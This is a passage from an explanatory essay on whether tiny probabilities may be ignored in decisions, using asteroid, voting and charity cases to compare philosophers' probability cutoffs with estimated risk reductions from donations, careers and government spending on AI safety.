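Whichever charity Shivani chooses, she prefers another. She prefers the AI charity to the malaria charity because it lowers the risk by two percentage points, which isn't below the cutoff. She prefers the malaria charity to the mixed charity because the one-point difference in risk is below the cutoff and saving two lives is better than saving one. She prefers the mixed charity to the AI charity because the difference in risk is again one point and saving one life is better than saving none.

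If she considers all three charities at once, the reduction from 5% to 3% consists of two steps of one percentage point each. Both are below the cutoff, so she ignores them and gives to the malaria charity. But if the mixed charity closes, the reduction becomes a single step of two points, which is above the cutoff, and she switches to the AI charity. Her choice between the malaria and AI charities therefore depends on whether the mixed charity exists, even though she wouldn't give to it.

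Tail Discounting avoids the difficulty with the space programmes, but Kosonen notes that a series of trades can leave someone who uses it paying for something they could have kept for free.

### When nobody's action is likely enough to matter

A person deciding alone might accept these oddities, but difference-making discounting also causes problems for groups. In Kosonen's asteroid case, each operator faces the same three possibilities as Shivani and ignores the one in which her own system stops the asteroid. In the other two, firing achieves nothing and has a small downside, so nobody fires. With the earlier figures, the chance of impact stays at 99%, although firing all thirty million systems would cut it to about 5%.

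The philosopher Derek Parfit called such situations Each-We Dilemmas, in which each person does better by a theory's standards but together they do worse by the same standards. The asteroid operators fail because they all follow the same rule, even though they want the same thing and care about everyone equally. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, people get a bad result because each looks after their own interests.

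People who maximise expected value don't have this problem. If nobody else fires, one launch saves about 800 of the world's 8 billion people in expectation. Even if all the others fire, it saves about 40. The same reasoning can justify voting, because a vote that decides an election affects millions of people. A cutoff blocks this reasoning for both launching and voting.

Cutoffs on outcomes can fail in a similar way if the danger comes from many separate threats, each improbable. Kosonen also imagines many asteroids, each unlikely to hit the Earth, and defence systems that can each aim at only one. An operator who applies the cutoff only to her own asteroid will ignore it, although at least one of the asteroids will probably hit.

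### Judging the group's chance

Kosonen's remedy is to ask whether the group has a non-negligible probability of making a difference, a principle she calls Collective Difference-Making. One way to apply it is to lower your cutoff until dilemmas like the asteroid case no longer arise. Another is to treat everyone's choices as if one person had to make them all in turn, and ignore the danger only if the total chance of success is below the cutoff.

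Shivani estimates that spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000, and she considers this large enough to count, so she shouldn't ignore her own contribution. But 1 in 100,000 is a tenth of Buffon's cutoff, so someone who uses his cutoff would ignore her contribution unless they assessed it as part of a larger group's or had a higher estimate of what the money achieves.

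It matters whether the chances are independent. If thirty million operators fire, each system gets a separate chance to hit the asteroid. If thirty million people pay Pascal's mugger, the chance that any of them gets a reward hardly rises, because he either has magic powers or he doesn't. The same is true of Thornley's stranger. Collective Difference-Making therefore supports firing at the asteroid and refusing both the mugger and the stranger, which is an attractive set of answers. In AI safety, the chances may be only partly independent. Different research projects can succeed or fail separately, but many could fail together if, for instance, companies refused to adopt any safety measure that slowed them down.

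To justify the principle, one has to explain why an individual should care about what a group can do. Kosonen considers several answers:

- **Groups have reasons of their own.** The operators together have a reason to stop the asteroid, and this gives each of them a reason to do her part.
- **A contribution can help without being decisive.** Julia Nefsky argues that an act can help to bring about a result if it is still open whether the result will happen and whether enough people will act. A vote can help to elect a good candidate who wins by thousands. But it isn't clear that Nefsky would extend this to the asteroid, since one system can stop it whatever the others do.
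- **People should follow the rules that would have the best results if everyone accepted them.** This view, called rule consequentialism, presumably favours a rule of firing at asteroids over a rule of ignoring them.
- **Your choice is evidence about other people's choices.** According to evidential decision theory, you should choose the act that would be the best news about what will happen. If the other operators think as you do, your decision to fire makes it likely that they will fire too. This works only if their reasoning is similar enough to yours.

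The principle is also hard to apply, because someone has to decide who belongs to the group, and it isn't obvious whether to include children, animals, aliens or future generations. If the group is too small, the dilemma comes back. Kosonen imagines many inhabited planets, each with one asteroid approaching and one defence system that will almost certainly miss. At least one planet will probably survive if they all fire, but if each considers only its own chance, none fires and all are destroyed.

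But including distant strangers means that their choices can change what you ought to do, even if you will never affect each other. An operator with the only defence system in the universe shouldn't fire it, but should if enough operators elsewhere have such systems, even though the chance of success is the same. If the group includes everyone who ever faces a tiny chance of doing good, the cutoff may never let anyone ignore a small probability.

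Nobody knows how many such people there are. Kosonen points out that this uncertainty can make the principle circular. Suppose there is a tiny chance that countless others face choices like yours. If you ignore that chance, you conclude that the group is small, which justifies ignoring the chance. If you take it into account, the group may be enormous, which justifies doing so.

Kosonen doesn't try to solve these problems, because she thinks her conclusion holds either way. If Collective Difference-Making is plausible, Shivani should take AI catastrophe into account, since the group's chance of preventing it is large enough. If it isn't plausible, difference-making discounting leads to disaster in the asteroid case, and people should reject that kind of discounting.

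### A consequentialist's reply

The second half of that argument assumes that a theory is implausible if everyone who follows it can fail together. A commenter on *Summary*, the account of Kosonen's work, disputes this. A consequentialist judges each option by its possible results. An operator can only choose whether to fire her own system. She can't fire all thirty million, so the probability that they would succeed together is irrelevant to her choice. The commenter can't choose which procedure everyone else follows, and asks why he should care what would happen if they all followed his.

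This is a strong objection to rule consequentialism and to the idea that groups have reasons of their own, at least for someone who cares only about results. It is weaker against evidential decision theory, since an operator whose choice is evidence about what the others will do can expect better results if she fires. The commenter finds that theory plausible, but doubts that it makes enough difference unless one counts similar people across a vast multiverse. He thinks such a multiverse quite likely exists, so he isn't convinced that difference-making discounting defeats the case for protecting the far future.

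The reply doesn't justify difference-making discounting. A consequentialist who judges options only by their possible results has no obvious reason to give doing nothing a special role. The commenter would compare the available options directly, which avoids this problem but brings back the circular preferences among the three charities. The probability of impact is also lower if the operator fires than if she doesn't. She needs a further reason to ignore that reduction, and her lack of control over the other operators isn't one.

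### Seatbelts and policies

Defenders of cutoffs accept that people should sometimes judge a habit instead of a single act, as with looking before crossing a road. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* makes this argument about seatbelts. Driving one mile carries about a 1 in 500 million risk of death, so a driver with a cutoff of 1 in 100 million who judged each mile separately would never wear a seatbelt. But the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100, well above the cutoff.

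The essay extends this to donations. A $10 gift to reduce the risk of AI catastrophe may have a negligible effect, but it could be part of a trillion-dollar effort with a substantial one. A commenter objects that a driver has far more influence over her own future journeys than over how humanity deals with existential risk. If she finds an excuse not to wear a seatbelt today, she can use the same excuse on many later journeys.

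The essay's author answers with an example about money. If a million dollars would have a worthwhile effect, it shouldn't matter whether you give it all at once, give it in $10 instalments, or give the last $10 after 99,999 other people have given theirs. The example is persuasive if the others have already given and the charity needs the full amount, because your $10 then has a large effect by itself. It is less persuasive if you don't know what the others will do, and the commenter's objection still applies in that case.

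It is also hard to define which risks should be grouped together. Another commenter asks about someone who will drive 250 miles and cycle 250 miles in her life, when each risk is below her cutoff but the total is above it. The author would combine them, since dying in a car is about as bad as dying on a bicycle. The commenter then imagines that all 8 billion people each accept a 1 in a million chance of something awful to avoid a trivial inconvenience, and about 8,000 of them suffer it. The author is inclined to say that everyone has acted rationally and the 8,000 are unlucky. But if each person's inconvenience would protect somebody else, he is much more inclined to add the risks together.

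Work on AI safety is closer to the second case, because it protects other people as well as the person doing it. But the author doesn't explain why a risk to someone else should be harder to ignore than an equal risk to oneself, and the commenter finds the distinction strange.

Evidence also suggests that people underrate what one person can do. Lewis, Srna and colleagues (2024), in *Misjudgment Exacerbates Collective Action Problems*, found that people often consider an action worthwhile for a group but not for an individual, even when the expected benefits are equally large relative to the costs. This suggests caution about the feeling that one person can't make a difference, though it doesn't refute difference-making discounting, which someone could defend on principle.

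Anyone whose own effect on the risk exceeds the cutoff can avoid these disputes about groups. Kosonen thinks this may be true of some large donors and some people who choose careers in reducing the risk.

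## How far do particular actions reduce the risk, and which cutoffs do the reductions fall below?

Kosonen uses an estimate that a $10,000 donation to AI safety lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 10 billion. That reduction is below every cutoff from Nicolaus Bernoulli's down to Tarsney's, but far above Monton's. Estimates for a career in AI safety range from about 1 in 4 million to 1 in 3,500, and spending $1 billion might lower the probability by 1 in 100,000 or more. These figures are all absolute reductions in probability, and nobody has measured any of them.

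### Where the 1 in 10 billion comes from

Shivani's figure goes back to Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They combined their assumed 0.1% risk with an estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. The absolute reduction is

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

Shivani's $10,000 is a hundred-thousandth of $1 billion, and Kosonen gives her a proportional share of the effect.

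The 0.1% has some evidence behind it, since the median in a survey of 352 AI researchers was 5%. There is almost no evidence for the 1% per $1 billion, which is Greaves and MacAskill's own judgement. They admit that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. An earlier version of their paper, quoted in the critical essay *Against longtermism*, supposes that $1 billion would lower the risk by 0.001%. The 2021 version gets the same figure by multiplying 0.1% by 1%, so they may have chosen those inputs to fit a result they already found plausible.

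The estimate also assumes that a gift reduces the risk in proportion to its size. Greaves and MacAskill think a small gift probably reduces it by more than its share, because donors fund the best projects first. For the same reason, a dollar probably achieves less in a larger field, so the estimate depends on when it was made. When they wrote, the only major foundation focusing on AI risk was spending less than $30 million a year on it, so $1 billion would have covered its grants for over thirty years. They call this neglect crucial to their argument.

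### The spending that reaches each cutoff

At this rate, each dollar lowers the risk by 1 in 100 trillion (10⁻¹⁴). Dividing a cutoff by that number gives the donation, in dollars, needed to reach it. The last column repeats the calculation for a 5% risk of catastrophe, again assuming that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk.

| Cutoff | Spending needed if the risk is 0.1% | Spending needed if the risk is 5% |
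|---|---|---|
| Jacob Bernoulli: 1 in 1,000 | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| Buffon: 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion | $200 million |
| Daniel Bernoulli: 1 in 100,000 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Condorcet: 1 in 144,768 | $690 million | $14 million |
| 1 in 1 million | $100 million | $2 million |
| Tarsney: 1 in 1 billion | $100,000 | $2,000 |
| Borel, terrestrial scale: 1 in 10¹⁵ | 10 cents | A fifth of a cent |
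| Monton: 1 in 2 × 10¹⁵ | 5 cents | A tenth of a cent |

If the risk of catastrophe is 0.1%, spending $1 billion reduces it by an amount above Condorcet's cutoff but below Buffon's. If the risk is 5%, the same spending reduces it by 1 in 2,000, which is five times Buffon's cutoff of 1 in 10,000. At that 5% risk, a $10,000 donation reduces the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 200 million, which is above Tarsney's cutoff but below a cutoff of one in a million.

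The assumption that risk falls in proportion to spending is unrealistic at the top of the table, where $100 billion would have to eliminate the 0.1% risk entirely. Further down the table, the assumption makes little difference. If each $1 billion removed 1% of the remaining risk, a reduction as large as Buffon's cutoff would cost about $10.5 billion instead of $10 billion. A more serious worry is that the same spending may not remove the same share of a 5% risk as of a 0.1% risk. If the risk is 5% because the problem is very hard, $1 billion may remove less than 1% of it.

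These details hardly affect where small donations fall against the cutoffs. A $10,000 donation would reduce the risk by one in a million only if $1 billion lowered the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points, which is more than most published estimates of the total risk. It would fall below Monton's cutoff only if the standard estimate were more than 200,000 times too high. Few people can give the $100 million needed, on the standard estimate, to reduce the risk by one in a million. Kosonen's example of such a donor, in 2022, was Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed later that year.

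It also matters whether a "1% reduction" is relative or absolute. According to *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, 80,000 Hours once estimated that another $100 million a year could reduce AI risk by 1%, but didn't make clear which it meant. If the risk is 10%, a relative reduction of 1% lowers it by 1 in 1,000, while an absolute reduction of one percentage point lowers it by 1 in 100. If the risk is 0.1%, the relative reduction lowers it by 1 in 100,000, and the absolute reduction is impossible because it is larger than the risk itself.

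### Asteroids and pandemics

Kosonen does the same calculation for asteroids, where the inputs are firmer. Astronomers have found nearly all the asteroids more than 10 km wide, and the chance that one they have missed hits the Earth in the next hundred years is about 1 in 150 million. If 1% of such impacts would cause extinction, the risk of extinction is 1 in 15 billion. Finding the remaining asteroids would cost at most $1.2 billion, and advance warning might cut the risk by 5%. Shivani's $10,000 pays for 1/120,000 of the search, so she lowers the risk by

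1/(15 × 10⁹) × 0.05 × 1/120,000 ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁷

This is less than a tenth of Monton's cutoff, so even Monton would ignore it.

The entire $1.2 billion search would lower the risk of extinction by only about 1 in 300 billion, which is below Tarsney's cutoff. People who cite asteroid searches as proof that we sensibly act on chances of one in a million are usually thinking of the chance of an impact. The effect of a search on the chance of extinction is far smaller. (Astronomers have other reasons to look, since a much smaller asteroid could destroy a city.)

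Kosonen starts from a 1 in 22,000 risk of extinction from pandemics this century and assumes that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut that risk by 1%. Shivani's share of that reduction is 1 in 50 trillion. The full $250 billion would lower the risk by less than one in a million, though Greaves and MacAskill consider the estimate very conservative.

*In Defense of Timidity* uses the pandemic figures to argue that individuals may ignore such small chances, but rich societies may not, because they can spend far more. The argument is weaker for AI. The paper's illustrative cutoff is one in a trillion, though it can range from one in a billion to one in a quadrillion depending on the case. Shivani's gift to AI safety reduces the risk by one in ten billion, a hundred times the illustrative cutoff, so it counts unless the case calls for a higher one.

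### Careers

A person who works on AI safety for decades can expect to do more than someone who gives $10,000. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* estimates how much more, using a unit called the microdoom, a one in a million reduction in the probability of existential catastrophe. It offers three models, which it describes as extremely naive:

- **Steady returns.** If increasing the field from 350 people to 10,000 would lower the risk by ten percentage points, each new person contributes about 10 microdooms.
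- **Diminishing returns.** Here a workforce of 100,000 would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, and every doubling on the way there helps equally. The 351st person contributes 0.2 × ln(351/350) ÷ ln(100,000) ≈ 0.00005, or about 50 microdooms (the post gives 49).
- **Unequal talent.** If the existing 350 people already lower the risk by ten points, the average is 286 microdooms each. But a tenth of them do 90% of the good, so the median person contributes only 31.

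Most of these figures are above Condorcet's cutoff, and only the average in the last model is above Buffon's. All of them assume a risk from AI of more than 20%. If the risk is 0.1% and an extra person removes the same fraction of it, 49 microdooms becomes about a quarter of a microdoom, or 1 in 4 million. Someone who accepts the sceptics' forecasts and a cutoff of one in a million could therefore ignore the effect of a whole career.

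Wiblin (2015), in *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response*, gives an example with a lower risk. Wiblin assumes a 10% chance that people create superintelligence within a century, and a 30% chance that working harder and earlier can solve the safety problem. A team of five is assumed to raise the chance of solving it by a hundredth of that 30%, or 0.3 percentage points. The team therefore has a 0.1 × 0.003 = 0.03% chance of making the AI significantly safer, and each member's share is 0.006%, or 60 in a million.

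Wiblin was illustrating what someone in the field might believe, and he says it would be reasonable to find his numbers far too optimistic. They are also out of date. He checked them by noting that five people would increase the existing effort by 20%, which implies a field of about 25. With diminishing returns like those in the second model, a newcomer to a field of 350 would reduce the risk by a fourteenth as much, or about 4 in a million. That moves the estimate from well above Condorcet's cutoff to below it.

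Some people accept estimates of this size and still decline to act on them. One online commenter, who thinks an individual lowers the risk by about 50 in a million or less, considers it Pascalian to devote a career to so small a chance. Another replied that nobody objects to a lottery with a 1 in 20,000 chance of winning if the prize is big enough to make the ticket a good buy. The first answered that it depends on how much of your life you have to give up for the ticket. That seems sensible to consider, but a cutoff doesn't account for it, because it is the same for an hour's work as for forty years of it.

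### The chance of deciding an election

Wiblin (2012), in *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either*, compares work on existential risk with voting and campaigning.

The chance that one vote decides an election depends on how many people vote and how close the race is. Suppose that 10 million other people vote, and that one candidate's share is equally likely to be anywhere between 45% and 55%. There are a million possible vote totals in that range, and only one is an exact tie, so your vote has a 1 in a million chance of deciding the election. If the polls show a clear favourite, the chance is much lower.

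On the more optimistic models, a researcher is 10 to 50 times as likely to prevent a catastrophe as this voter is to decide the election. Shivani's donation is 10,000 times less likely to prevent one than the voter is to decide the election if the risk of catastrophe is 0.1%, and 200 times less likely if it is 5%. The comparison therefore supports changing careers much more than donating. Even for careers it isn't quite fair, because voting takes an hour or so and a career takes about 80,000. Spread over a career, a chance of 50 in a million is less than one in a billion per hour. The catastrophe would be far worse than losing an election, but under a cutoff, that difference matters only if the probability is high enough to count. Many people also vote out of duty, and would do so even if they knew the result in advance.

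Pilots' precautions don't have this complication. As *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* notes, a pilot who skips the pre-flight briefing may still cope if something goes wrong, so one briefing reduces the chance of a crash by far less than one in a million. But a pilot flies thousands of times and can treat briefings as a habit, whereas most people who choose a career in AI safety make that choice only once.

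### What governments could achieve

Governments can spend enough to reduce the risk by more than most cutoffs. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis can justify governments doing more, without requiring them to care about the distant future.

The economist Charles Jones explains in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that a person whose life is worth $10 million by the usual methods would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death. If AI poses a risk of that size, spread over twenty years, spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it could be worthwhile. In most versions of his model, we should spend at least 1% of GDP a year, even if we give no weight to future generations. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) quotes him as saying the right number is "way bigger than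 anything we're spending now".

Jones's answer depends on how much the spending reduces the risk, which he has to assume. *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, an investment newsletter, reports that his model recommends spending 5.9% of GDP if that cuts the risk by 20% instead of half. For a 1% risk, a 20% cut is an absolute reduction of 1 in 500, and a 50% cut is a reduction of 1 in 200. Both reductions are above Buffon's cutoff and Jacob Bernoulli's cutoff of 1 in 1,000, but below Bernoulli's other cutoff of 1 in 100.

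His figures can also be used to check the standard estimate. One per cent of American GDP is roughly $300 billion a year. If each $1 billion removed 1% of the risk, a third of that sum, $100 billion, would eliminate it. Nobody believes that, so the rate can hold only for much smaller sums and is of little use to a government estimating what a very large programme would achieve.

### Average effects and decisive ones

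Most of these estimates divide what a large group could achieve by the number of people or dollars, which gives an average. Difference-making discounting instead depends on the probability that the outcome would change if one person stayed away. Suppose a safety project needs 100 researchers and has 200. Each can claim 1/200 of the credit for its success, but none is decisive, because the project would succeed without any one of them. If it has exactly 100, each researcher is decisive, and their individual effects add up to 100 times what the project achieves.

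The 286 microdooms in the third career model are an average of this kind. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* makes the same objection to that post's estimate. If 1,000 researchers have some chance of averting disaster, 500 probably have much more than half that chance, so one more researcher adds less than the average. In the second model, 350 people lower the risk by about ten percentage points, an average of roughly 290 microdooms each, but the next person to join adds only about 50. Buffon's cutoff of 100 microdooms lies between those two figures.

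The commenter suggests estimating what share of the risk each doubling of effort removes, and mentions 5% to 10%. One person joining a field of 350 adds about 0.4% of a doubling. If the risk of catastrophe is 5%, the newcomer lowers it by 10 to 20 in a million, which is above Condorcet's cutoff. If the risk is 0.1%, the reduction is about 0.2 to 0.4 in a million. Another commenter doubts that risk falls smoothly as effort grows, since a brilliant researcher may achieve nothing alone but a great deal as part of a whole organisation.

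Cutoffs also cause a problem because researchers differ in talent. The post argues that someone who doesn't yet know how good a researcher they will be should use the average for the field, not the median. That is correct for expected value, but with a cutoff, a student can begin a career expecting to avert 286 microdooms, which is above Buffon's cutoff, learn a few years later that they are a typical researcher, and conclude that the 31 they now expect to avert count for nothing.

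### Actions that raise the risk

Shivani's table left out the chance that safety work does harm, and another comment on the post lists several ways it could. Reassuring research can give decision-makers a false sense of safety. Researchers have career reasons to publish striking ideas, including ones that help people build dangerous systems. Fixing small failures may prevent a minor disaster that would have taught people to take more care. The comment also quotes Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy on Michael Nielsen's suggestion that early warnings about AI helped bring about DeepMind and OpenAI and so accelerated progress. Berger didn't endorse this suggestion but thought it showed how well-meant warnings could do harm.

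An action's net reduction in risk is the chance that it prevents a catastrophe minus the chance that it causes one. Greaves and MacAskill argue that it would be overly pessimistic to think safety research is as likely to backfire as to succeed. Even if they are right, the net reduction may be small. For example, if backfiring is nine-tenths as likely as success, the net reduction is a tenth of the chance of success.

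A cutoff can also distort the comparison between an action's benefits and harms. Suppose a career has a 120 in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 90 in a million chance of causing one, for a net reduction of 30 in a million. Someone who applies Buffon's cutoff of 100 in a million to each chance separately counts only the benefit, which makes the reduction look four times as large as it is. If the two chances were reversed, they would count only the harm. Applying the cutoff to the net figure avoids this problem, but 30 in a million is below the cutoff, so the career is treated as no better than doing nothing even though it lowers the risk.

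The table lists the main estimates from smallest to largest. They don't subtract any chance that the actions do harm. The government's 20% cut is an assumption, and the vote is included for comparison.

| Action | Risk assumed | Absolute reduction | Buffon: 1 in 10,000 | Condorcet: 1 in 144,768 | 1 in 1 million | Tarsney: 1 in 1 billion | Monton: 1 in 2 × 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 for asteroid detection | 1 in 15 billion | 1 in 3 × 10¹⁶ | below | below | below | below | below |
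| $10,000 for pandemic prevention | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 50 trillion | below | below | below | below | above |
| $10,000 for AI safety | 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion | below | below | below | below | above |
| $10,000 for AI safety | 5% | 1 in 200 million | below | below | below | above | above |
| One more AI safety researcher, diminishing returns | 0.1% | 1 in 4 million | below | below | below | above | above |
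| One vote among 10 million, close election | Not applicable | 1 in 1 million | below | below | equal | above | above |
| $1 billion for AI safety | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | below | above | above | above | above |
| One more AI safety researcher, steady returns | Over 20% | 1 in 100,000 | below | above | above | above | above |
| One more AI safety researcher, diminishing returns | Over 20% | 1 in 20,000 | below | above | above | above | above |
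| One member of Wiblin's team of five | 10% chance of superintelligence | 1 in 17,000 | below | above | above | above | above |
| Average existing AI safety researcher | Over 20% | 1 in 3,500 | above | above | above | above | above |
| $1 billion for AI safety | 5% | 1 in 2,000 | above | above | above | above | above |
| Government programme that cuts the risk by 20% | 1% | 1 in 500 | above | above | above | above | above |

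## Can any particular cutoff be justified?

Nobody has found a convincing argument for one exact cutoff. Everyday judgements make some cutoffs look too high and others too low, but they leave open a range from roughly 1 in a million to 1 in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). The estimates of how much a $10,000 donation to AI safety reduces the risk of catastrophe, from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 200 million, fall within that range. People can therefore agree on the size of the reduction and still disagree about whether it is small enough to ignore.

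### What sensible people ignore

Nicolaus Bernoulli and Buffon both argued from their own impressions of what sensible people disregard. Neugebauer tested whether people ignore small probabilities by using his shortened versions of the coin game, in which the prize stops doubling at a fixed maximum. With a maximum of €16, the game pays €3 on average. Each doubling of the maximum adds 50 cents, so a game with a maximum of €1,024 pays €6 on average. People who consider every possibility have a reason to offer more for the longer games, while people who ignore small probabilities should stop raising their offers at some point.

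In a student restaurant in Hannover, researchers asked 361 people, mostly students, for the most they would pay for one version of the game. In Granada, about 230 economics students bid their own money in auctions. The highest bidder played for real and paid the second-highest bid, so bidders had no reason to offer less than they thought the game was worth.

| Largest prize | Median offer, Hannover survey | Median bid, Granada auctions |
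|---|---|---|
| €10 | €1.00 | – |
| €16 | €2.00 | €1.10 |
| €32 | €3.00 | €1.58 |
| €50 | €3.00 | – |
| €64 | – | €1.50 |
| €100 | €3.00 | – |
| €128 | – | €1.94 |
| €1,000 | €3.00 | – |
| €1,024 | – | €2.00 |

Offers rose when the maximum prize went from €16 to €32, but did not rise significantly for larger maximums. In the €32 game, the two largest prizes each have a probability of 1/32. Neugebauer concludes that people ignore outcomes less likely than that, as Nicolaus had supposed, although elsewhere in the same paper he puts the boundary at 1/16 or 1/64. His earlier auctions among 137 students in Hannover gave a similar result. The median bid was between €1.50 and about €2 whether the largest prize was €250, €1,000, €10,000 or unlimited.

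These results are weaker than they look. In the restaurant, 99 people said they would pay €5 or more, but only 19 of them bought the game when the researchers offered it for €5. Each comparison between two of the larger games had less than a 50% chance of detecting a small difference. Neugebauer calculates a combined chance of 98.6% by multiplying the comparisons' error rates as if they were independent, but several comparisons share a group of subjects.

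Cramer's proposal that the pleasure of winning grows with the square root of the prize could also explain the bids without a cutoff. On that assumption, the €32 game is worth €2.50 and the €1,024 game €2.84. Groups of about fifty bidders are too small to reveal a 34-cent difference reliably, so people who ignored no small probabilities could have made much the same bids.

Even if people ignore a 1 in 64 chance of winning €64, they may not ignore the same chance of a disaster. Neugebauer quotes the economist Paul Samuelson, who thought it reasonable to ignore the small chance of finding a dollar on the way to work, but not the small chance of a great disaster. Neugebauer recommends insuring against rare disasters but not betting significant amounts on them.

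People take precautions against very small risks of death. Many cyclists wear helmets, which cost little, although *Some thoughts on fanaticism* puts the risk of death at only about 1 in a million per 35 miles. People who skip a precaution aren't necessarily ignoring the risk, because the precaution may be too expensive or inconvenient. At the £1.65 million per death that HSE used in 2008, removing a 1 in a million risk is worth £1.65, and removing Buffon's 1 in 10,000 risk of dying today is worth £165. Borel's Parisians would have lost far more than £1.65 by staying at home, so going out doesn't show that they treated the danger of traffic as zero. Only refusing a free and effortless way to remove the danger would show that.

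The same caution applies to people who cite seatbelts in support of spending on AI safety. In the essay's example, $100 million could either save 100,000 people now or buy a 1 in a million chance of saving 10¹⁴ future lives. The sacrifice is a billionth of the possible gain, so the comparison works only if fastening a seatbelt is about a billionth as bad as dying. The essay expresses doubt that it is. But if fastening a seatbelt takes a second, it uses about a billionth of the time left to someone with forty years to live, so the comparison isn't absurd.

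### How often a chance comes up

Kaj Sotala's rule, that you may ignore anything you would expect to happen less than once in your life, has some mathematical support. In 1945 William Feller worked out a fair price for playing the coin game n times. According to Neugebauer, it is ½ log₂ n coins per game, or about 10 coins per game for a million games. A player gets practically the same answer by ignoring every ending with a probability below 1/n, because about log₂ n endings remain and each adds half a coin. Over the n games, she would expect each ignored ending to happen less than once.

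The formula doesn't work for a single game. With n = 1 it gives a price of zero, although the game always pays at least one coin. Sotala's rule also fails for anything that can happen to a person only once, so it would let a driver ignore her 1 in 100 lifetime chance of dying in a crash. A limit below one expected occurrence, which Sotala allows, could avoid this, but people would still have to justify choosing 0.001 over 0.0001.

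Extinction can also happen only once, so the expected number of extinctions equals the probability of extinction. The unadjusted rule would let people ignore even a 90% chance of it.

*Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging*, a survey of ways to choose a cutoff, adds that it would be selfish to count only the bets that pay off in one's own lifetime. If each generation funds research with a 1 in 100 chance of ending a disease, no generation should expect to succeed, but one of the first hundred probably will. Counting other people lowers the cutoff for a daily risk from 1 in 29,000 for one person to about 1 in 230 trillion for 8 billion people. According to the survey, it is unclear why anyone should stop there, since there may be other universes in which the bet pays off.

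The argument from repetition is more useful for setting a limit on risks to everyone. Suppose humanity introduces a technology every ten years that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction. It would then last about 10,000 years on average. To have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, it would have to keep each risk down to about 1 in a million. For the same chance of lasting a billion years, the limit would have to be a thousand times lower. The limit therefore depends on how long one wants humanity to survive. The argument also relies on small risks adding up, which is a reason to keep track of them, so it does little to justify treating them as zero.

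### Subjective within reason

Monton holds that the choice of cutoff is subjective within reason, and he offers 1 in 2 quadrillion only as his own. He therefore doesn't have to prove that one number is correct, but he still has to explain which numbers are unreasonable.

Some cutoffs are clearly too high. A parent who used Buffon's 1 in 10,000 for a single decision wouldn't spend a minute getting a vaccine that removed a 1 in 20,000 chance of her child's death. Other cutoffs are too low to serve their purpose. With a cutoff of 1 in 10²⁰, Bostrom's Pascal would still hand over his wallet, because he thinks there is a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance that the mugger will keep his promise. If reasonable people must act on chances of 1 in a million and refuse this mugger, their cutoffs have to lie between 1 in a million and 1 in 10¹⁶. Neither boundary is firm, because the parent could treat vaccination as a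 lifelong policy and Pascal could decide that his estimate was too high.

The highest cutoff in this range is ten billion times the lowest. Suppose two officials agree that a new technology has a 1 in a billion chance of killing all 8 billion people. The official with a cutoff of 1 in a million counts no expected deaths, while the one with Monton's cutoff counts eight. They have the same evidence and care about the same things, and nothing either could learn about the technology would settle which cutoff is better.

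People differ in how much risk they like to take, and few think there is one correct attitude. That is a fair defence of a subjective cutoff for choices that affect only the person making them. It is less convincing for officials who decide on behalf of others, which is why Jacob Bernoulli wanted magistrates to fix a standard in advance. A subjective cutoff also makes it easy to dismiss an unwelcome probability by setting the cutoff just above it.

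### The chain of gambles

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) uses the devil's trades to argue against any cutoff. Someone with a cutoff must refuse the first trade that takes the probability below it, even if the devil offers far more than the usual tenfold increase in years.

| Cutoff | Last trade accepted | First trade refused | Drop in probability that no prize can outweigh |
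|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon: 1 in 10,000 | 9,205 | 9,206 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 13,808 | 13,809 | 1 in 1 billion |
| Monton: 1 in 2 × 10¹⁵ | 35,214 | 35,215 | 1 in 2 × 10¹⁸ |

With a cutoff of 1 in a million, trade 13,808 leaves her with a 1.0006 in a million chance of a very long life. The next trade would reduce that to 0.9996 in a million, so she refuses it. It would have lowered her chance by 1 in a billion, yet on the first trade she accepted a reduction of 1 in 1,000, a million times as much, for the same tenfold gain.

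By then she already holds the kind of long shot that a cutoff is supposed to rule out. A lower cutoff would leave her with an even longer shot, and a higher one would make her ignore more serious risks. Beckstead and Thomas see no way to choose a cutoff that excludes all the objectionable long shots and nothing else.

They also describe a machine that saves 1,000 people if a certain raffle ticket wins. An upgraded machine would save 10,000, but 1% of the time it fails and saves only 999. Suppose the ticket has a 1.005 in a million chance of winning and the cutoff is 1 in a million. The upgraded machine's chance of saving 10,000 people is then about 0.995 in a million, which is below the cutoff. Both Naive Discounting and Tail Discounting therefore favour the old machine, even though the upgrade would almost certainly save 9,000 more people if the ticket won.

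Beckstead and Thomas think the problem is worse for harms. With the same cutoff of 1 in a million, a chance just above the cutoff that one person gets a headache counts as worse than a chance just below it that everyone dies.

None of this proves that people should do without a cutoff, because the alternatives have costs as well. Fanatics, for example, have difficulty with infinite rewards. If a tiny chance of a long enough life is better than any ordinary life, the same chance of living for ever must be at least as good. A fanatic should therefore prefer any chance of living for ever, however small, to any finite life that is certain. (Fanaticism also conflicts with principles about when one gamble is better than another, which matter more for whether rounding down can be fully rational.)

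### Vague and flexible cutoffs

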